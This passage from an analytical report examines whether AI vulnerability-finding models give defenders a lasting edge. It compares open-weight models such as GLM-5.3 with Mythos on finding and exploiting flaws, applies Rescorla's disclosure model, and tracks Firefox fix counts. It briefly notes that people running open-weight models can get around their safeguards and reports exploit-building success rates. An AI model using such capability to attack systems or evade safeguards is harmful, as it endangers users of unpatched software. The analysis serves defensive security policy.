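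### How long the lead lasts

Anthropic can restrict only its own models. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it. CAISI, the American government centre that tests AI models, notes in its full report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. The developer can't ban these users or take back their copies.

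The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. SecureWorld's *Alert* put it in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security firms Semgrep and Graphistry had found it level with leading American models on tests of finding and investigating flaws. If these findings are right, open models were already good enough for attackers to search public code, and withholding Mythos gave little protection.

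There is strong evidence that attackers' abilities are close when it comes to finding flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite an October study in which another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, searched a production codebase with a published set of tools, and 94.5 per cent of its reports proved true. Outside firms confirmed about the same share of Anthropic's findings, though the code and the reviewers were different.

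But GLM-5.2 was a weaker attacker than Mythos. CAISI (2026) judged its overall cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which had exploited Firefox only twice in several hundred runs. AISI found the same on 70 short tasks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of 32 and then stalled.

GLM-5.2 is also large, with 744 billion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they need about 744 gigabytes of memory, more than forty times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. These results therefore don't support the further claim that small open models, which run on an ordinary computer, are already enough. But attackers can rent larger machines cheaply. AISI estimated that a long run on its ranges cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't get as far.

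The gap in exploitation closed soon afterwards. CAISI found that Kimi K3, another open Chinese model, outperformed GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in building an exploit. Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 in August. Lbath and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own comparison on flaws in browser engines, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12 per cent of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 per cent. Chance alone could move the 12 per cent by about three points either way, so the test doesn't show that either model is better. Anthropic sells its models, so it had no commercial reason to overstate a free competitor's abilities, though the result does support its warnings about open models.

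Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at exploiting flaws. Z.ai spent that time testing and strengthening its safeguards, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners helped. The journalists Baptista and Chen quote a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who saw the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were managing such risks better. They also report that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos. Two weeks is a very short head start for defenders, and CAISI says users can get around the kind of safeguards Z.ai added.

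Estimates of how far open models lag behind depend on the task:

| Comparison | Open models behind by |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, short tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5, simulated intrusion (AISI) | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, browser exploits (Lbath and colleagues) | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, twelve security benchmarks (Lbath and colleagues) | about 8 months |
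| First expert-level results in finding real flaws (Lbath and colleagues) | about 14 months |

The last figure is the longest partly because it is based on the first published use of a model on real software, which can come well after the model's release. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its measurements the lead appears to be shrinking. It considers its result on intrusions weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. A longer lag on intrusions is still plausible, since one mistake in a long attack can ruin all the later steps.

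A lag of a few months still leaves defenders with the better model at any given moment, because the leading companies have moved on too. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected users by the time GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an attacker whose model is *m* months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(*m* ÷ 4.7),

which is 1.8 for four months and 2.8 for seven. That matters in a long intrusion. It matters much less for a flaw that the older model can already exploit, which remains just as dangerous until somebody fixes it.

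Whether the lead was long enough therefore depends on when each project's code was first searched. Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview about 140 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors, has seen a median of 96 to 119 days from report to fix in every year since 2016, according to Lbath and colleagues. Take 110 days for the fix, and assume 40 for installation and one for the exploit. In the earlier formula, users of software that a partner searched on the first day are exposed for

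110 + 40 − 1 − 140 = 9 days.

If the search began on 1 July, the lead was about 60 days and the exposure is 89 days. OSS Scanner opened to maintainers on 8 October, about six weeks after anyone could download GLM-5.3. Its scans use newer models than Mythos Preview and may find flaws that GLM-5.3 would miss, but attackers had a head start on those maintainers in searching for the flaws that both can find.

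## Does fixing flaws leave fewer for attackers?

A head start of a few months helps defenders in the long run only if serious flaws eventually become scarce. If thousands of flaws equally useful to attackers remain after every round of repairs, an attacker with a similar model can find another. Repairs could also make things worse, because each published fix reveals a flaw that attackers might never have found themselves.

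### Rescorla's objection

In 2004 the security specialist Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, turned that worry into a calculation. He imagined a researcher who is the first person anywhere to find a certain flaw and who can either report it or keep quiet. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, and attackers use the flaw against everyone who hasn't installed it. Call the damage from those public attacks *P*. If she keeps quiet, there is a chance *r* that an attacker finds the flaw later. He and his associates exploit it in secret, doing damage *S*, until somebody notices. Then the vendor publishes a fix and the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected damage only if

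*r* × (*S* + *P*) > *P*.

When *r* is 10 per cent, secret attacks have to do more than nine times as much damage as public ones. Rescorla thought they probably did less than a tenth as much. He argued that attackers who often use a secret flaw tend to reveal it, whereas many machines stay unpatched for months after a fix is released.

He estimated *r* from a government database of vulnerabilities. If flaws are so plentiful that years of searching hardly reduce the supply, two people will rarely find the same one. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and FreeBSD 4.0, he found no clear decline in the rate of discovery as the software aged. Even when he read the data in a way that exaggerated the decline, the supply took years to halve. (He gives both 2.5 and 3.5 years, and his fitted curve implies about 2.8.)

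Rescorla concluded that the evidence didn't justify the effort of finding flaws, not that finding them was certainly harmful. He said the answer would change with automatic patching, which would reduce *P*, or with faster exploits, which would increase it, and both have since arrived.

In a mailing-list thread with the same title, Thor Lancelot Simon (2004) objected that long experience had taught him the opposite about *r*: other people were likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla replied that this was an open question that nobody had studied enough.

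### How often two people find the same flaw

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities for RAND, an American think tank. On average, 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its publication, according to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* (2017). Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two different parties had reported the same vulnerability, among more than 2,600 from Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL.

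The last column below applies Rescorla's formula to their results. It shows how many times as much damage secret attacks must do as public ones before reporting a flaw is worthwhile. The RAND percentages come from CyberScoop.

| Estimate | Flaws found again | Secret damage needed |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, after 90 days | 0.87% | 114 times |
| RAND, after a year | 5.7% | 17 times |
| Herr and colleagues, all four products | 12.7% | 7 times |
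| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 3.6 times |
| RAND, after 14 years | 40% | 1.5 times |

The two groups probably got different results because they studied different kinds of search. Researchers who report flaws to Google often look at the same new code at the same time, and for Chrome and Android more than 60 per cent of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. People who collect flaws in secret have more reason to choose ones that others will miss. Neither group could count attackers who found a reported flaw and told nobody, so none of these figures is quite Rescorla's *r*. But unless *r* was far higher than these figures, his objection was strong in 2017.

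These estimates describe people working by hand or with fuzzers, and even their searches weren't independent. Herr and colleagues point out that the Heartbleed flaw sat in OpenSSL for years before two teams found it within days of each other. Thousands of people now search the same public code with a handful of models, which should make such coincidences more common.

There are signs that different searchers are finding the same flaws more often. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) mentions a recent increase in duplicate reports, and outside researchers who found a flaw before Mozilla's own tools did. Mozilla responded by giving its automated tools a seven-day first claim on new flaws. curl has also had many duplicates, and Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw in PHP on the same day. None of this provides a new percentage for the table. The overlap is also far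 from complete, since AISLE found vulnerabilities in curl that Mythos and OpenAI's scanner had missed.

### A thousand flaws

The number of flaws left for attackers depends on how many of the flaws they know about are also found and fixed by defenders. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which defenders fix 500 and attackers secretly know 50. If the two searches are independent, defenders will fix about half of the attackers' 50, leaving about 25. If both sides use similar models and defenders fix 80 per cent of the attackers' flaws, only 10 remain.

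That is the result for people who install the patches. On a system without them, all 50 of the attackers' flaws still work, and the fixes have pointed out more than 400 others. Let *u* be the share of systems without the patches, and suppose attackers can turn every published fix into an exploit. An average system is then open to

25 + 500 × *u* flaws

if the searches were independent, and 10 + 500 × *u* if they overlapped. Had the defenders done nothing, it would have been open to 50. Publishing the fixes therefore does net harm when more than 5 per cent of systems stay unpatched in the first case, or more than 8 per cent in the second. Those percentages are also the values of *r* in the example, because the attackers already held 25 or 40 of the 500 flaws that the defenders fixed.

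Attackers can't turn every fix into an exploit, so the limits are less strict. Mythos Preview built exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches.

| Published fixes that attackers can exploit | Harm begins above (independent searches) | Harm begins above (similar models) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% unpatched | 8% unpatched |
| 4 in 10 | 12% | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 47% |

The unpatched share is highest on release day and then falls, so an average over time is a fairer measure. If everyone takes 11 days to install a patch, the average over a year is 3 per cent, and publishing helps in every row. If everyone takes 40 days, the average is 11 per cent, and publishing does harm in the top row. But attackers might otherwise have kept their flaws for 6.9 years, the average life in the RAND study. Over that period, a 40-day delay gives an average of under 2 per cent. People who never install the patch count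 as unpatched throughout. Roughly half of PHP sites run versions with no official fix, and with 50 per cent unpatched, publishing does harm in every row.

All of this assumes that attackers hold only 50 flaws, the number AI is most likely to change. Suppose models let them find 400 of the 1,000. With independent searches, the defenders' work removes 200 of those and *r* rises to 40 per cent. With an 80 per cent overlap, it removes 320 and *r* is 64 per cent. In that second case, publishing the fixes does harm only if more than 64 per cent of systems stay unpatched, even if attackers can exploit every one of them.

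The case for finding and fixing flaws first is stronger because attackers have similar models, a point Sild and Woodruff raised against Anthropic. Rescorla's researcher protected people by staying silent about her flaw because nobody else was likely to find it. If an attacker with a subscription will soon find it too, her silence won't protect people for long.

Rescorla's answer was that people are better off if damage comes later. With an average wait of about four years and standard discount rates of 3 to 12 per cent a year, he put the saving at 11 to 34 per cent of the damage. With an average wait of three months, the same method gives at most about 3 per cent.

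The models that increase *r* also make it easier to build an exploit from a fix, which moves defenders towards the top row of the table. In that row, finding flaws first still helps defenders, but only if people install patches quickly.

The example treats all flaws as equally useful, and an attacker may need only one, so someone left with 10 working flaws instead of 50 can still get in. Reducing the number of flaws helps more when defences are layered. To take over Firefox, an attacker normally needs at least one flaw in the code that displays web pages and another to escape the sandbox. Going from 25 of each to 5 of each removes 80 per cent of the flaws but cuts the possible pairs from 625 to 25, a drop of 96 per cent.

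### Does the supply run down?

The example also assumes a fixed supply of flaws, but real programs keep changing. *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 paper by Ozment and Schechter, tested Rescorla's finding on OpenBSD, a system whose complete history was public. They chose it because its developers put security first, and reasoned that if the supply of flaws wasn't shrinking there, it probably wasn't shrinking anywhere. They traced 140 vulnerabilities from a period of seven and a half years back to the version that introduced each one.

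Of these, 87 were already in the first version they studied. People fixed 55 of the 87 during the first seven releases and 32 during the next eight. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that this decline was real, but it was slow. The median flaw survived at least 2.6 years. They couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so some of the decline might have come from people losing interest. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox, and found that both became less vulnerable with time.

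Old code can therefore become more secure with age, at least when people keep examining and repairing it. On the pre-AI evidence, Rescorla was too pessimistic about depletion, but halving the supply of flaws over several years does little to stop an attacker who needs only one this week. The question for 2026 is whether AI models have shortened that time to months.

### Firefox after the 271 fixes

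Firefox offers the best evidence, because Mozilla has searched it harder than almost any other program and published its counts. Version 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla's engineers rate a flaw high if the crash it causes looks exploitable, without building an exploit to check. One flaw they described was 20 years old.

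Bobby Holley, a Mozilla engineer, wrote in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Until now, he argued, machines could find some flaws easily, but only scarce experts could find the rest. An attacker could devote months of expert time to a single flaw, while no defender had enough experts to do that for the whole browser. If a model can find everything an expert can, those months of work no longer give the attacker an advantage.

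Holley wrote that "the defects are finite." He had seen no type of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview couldn't, and none that an elite researcher couldn't have found. He also doubted that future models would discover bizarre new kinds. People designed Firefox in modules so that others could understand it, and he thought this limited how strange its flaws could be.

That is surely true, but it doesn't tell anyone how many there are. Two weeks later his colleagues wrote that they hadn't yet reached the bottom. The monthly counts since then are mixed:

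| Period | Security fixes in Firefox per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 21.5 |
| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| May to October 2026 | roughly 130 or more |

The 2025 average is from Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). The last row is an estimate. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that since February Mozilla had released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same part of 2025. If the 2025 average applies, that is about 1,350 fixes in nine months. About 550 of them came by the end of April.

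The fall after April is what one would expect if the first thorough search had cleared a backlog. But Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). That is more than the estimate for an average month since April, even though Mozilla had halved its release cycle by then. The new flaws were also about as severe, with Mozilla rating 108 of the 167 (65 per cent) high, compared with 66 per cent of the 271.

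These counts aren't directly comparable with older ones because Mozilla has changed how it reports bugs. In April it grouped 316 internally reported bugs under three CVE numbers. It now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw its own staff find (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). The 167 is therefore close to a count of bugs, and is far larger than the number of CVEs in any release before the change.

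OpenAI then announced in November that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox (EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026)). Mozilla had already been searching with Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models for about nine months. Either the new model could find flaws that the older ones missed, or recent changes to Firefox had added flaws, and probably both. If each new model is better at searching, the number of flaws found can stay steady even as fewer remain. Ozment and Schechter likewise couldn't separate the number of flaws from the effort spent looking for them. So the counts don't refute Holley, but they give no sign yet that Firefox is close to running out of flaws.

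Attackers may still be worse off. Holley believes that early access let Mozilla fix many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Firefox 150 came out about four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, which supports his view. Antipov reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can use the published fixes to exploit some of the flaws, but no signs that it would have found them unaided. The published fixes therefore put anyone still running an old Firefox in more danger.

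Mozilla's best evidence of lasting progress comes from attacks that failed. Researchers had repeatedly escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with *prototypes*, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects get their behaviour. Mozilla changed the browser so that nobody could alter the prototypes in its privileged part, instead of patching each case. Its engineers later found many failed attempts by AI models to use this route in the logs of their AI searches. A design change can remove a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found, and a published description of it helps attackers much less than a patch for a single mistake does.

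curl is a much smaller program, so its flaws should run out sooner. Stenberg thinks the newer findings are less serious and that the wave of reports will probably slow. OSS Scanner's minor findings in November fit his view, but the same scanner had found curl's worst flaw in years less than two months earlier.

### New code, new flaws

A program's supply of flaws depends on how many arrive as well as how many people fix. If the number is stable, then

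flaws present = new flaws per year × average life of a flaw in years.

Suppose developers add 100 flaws a year to a program, and each survives for three years on average. The program then contains 300 flaws at any time. Now suppose AI lets the developers write eight times as much code, the increase Anthropic reports for its own engineers, with as many mistakes per line as before. They add 800 flaws a year, and to keep the total at 300 they have to fix each one within four and a half months on average.

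AI-written code may have more or fewer flaws per line than that, and the BaxBench figure that Snyk used can't show which. Human developers weren't clearly improving before AI arrived. Shi and colleagues found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones, even though the programs they work on have become safer. Ozment and Schechter found that OpenBSD's releases ranged from no reported vulnerabilities to 33 per million lines of new or altered code, which shows that the rate depends heavily on what people change and how carefully they do it.

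Ordinary business software, by contrast, may gain flaws as it ages. SoS-VO's *Apps Gain More Security Flaws as They Get Older* summarises figures from Veracode, a company that sells security testing. When first scanned, 32 per cent of applications had vulnerabilities, but after five years in use nearly 70 per cent had at least one. Veracode profits from such findings, and one minor flaw is enough to put an application in the 70 per cent. Still, few companies maintain their software as carefully as OpenBSD's developers do.

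The same models can check new code before anyone uses it. Mozilla planned in May to scan each patch as it entered the code, and Antipov reports that its developers now check new changes for flaws. If such checks catch 90 per cent of the 800 flaws before release, 80 a year reach users, fewer than the original 100. If they catch 80 per cent, 160 reach users. The checks must catch 87.5 per cent to keep the number at 100, and people outside a project can't easily tell whether its checks do.

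Holley worries in a footnote that as AI does more of the development, codebases could gradually outgrow human understanding, and the complexity of their flaws might then grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. His argument that the supply of flaws is finite depends on people being able to understand Firefox's code. A company that accepts whatever code its agents produce can't rely on that.

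### The long run, and software nobody maintains

Holley's forecast is much like the one Anthropic's researchers made in April, that defenders will have a lasting advantage after a difficult transition. This is plausible for browsers, the big operating systems and the best-run open-source projects. Their developers can search for flaws before release, fix them and deliver the patch automatically. An attacker with an equally good model then searches code that the defenders have already searched.

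Firefox needed a lot of help to get even this far. More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, Anthropic gave Mozilla early access to its model, and most users receive updates automatically. A library maintained by one volunteer has no such team, might get a free scan instead of early access, and can't control whether its users receive the fixes.

The defenders' advantage doesn't extend to software without a maintainer. A router whose manufacturer has stopped supporting it keeps every flaw it was sold with, however easy those flaws become to find. An AI model might write a good patch, but usually only the manufacturer can send it to the devices. In Rescorla's terms, *r* approaches 100 per cent as attackers' models improve, which would normally be the best reason to report a flaw. But when no fix will follow, reporting the flaw brings public attacks sooner without preventing the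 secret ones.

Publishing a flaw can still help an owner who can act on it. A company can disconnect an old device, put a firewall in front of it or buy a new one, and it's more likely to do so if it knows about a specific flaw. Attackers will also hear about the flaw, but the owner of a forgotten website or a cheap camera probably won't, so these systems become less secure as they age.
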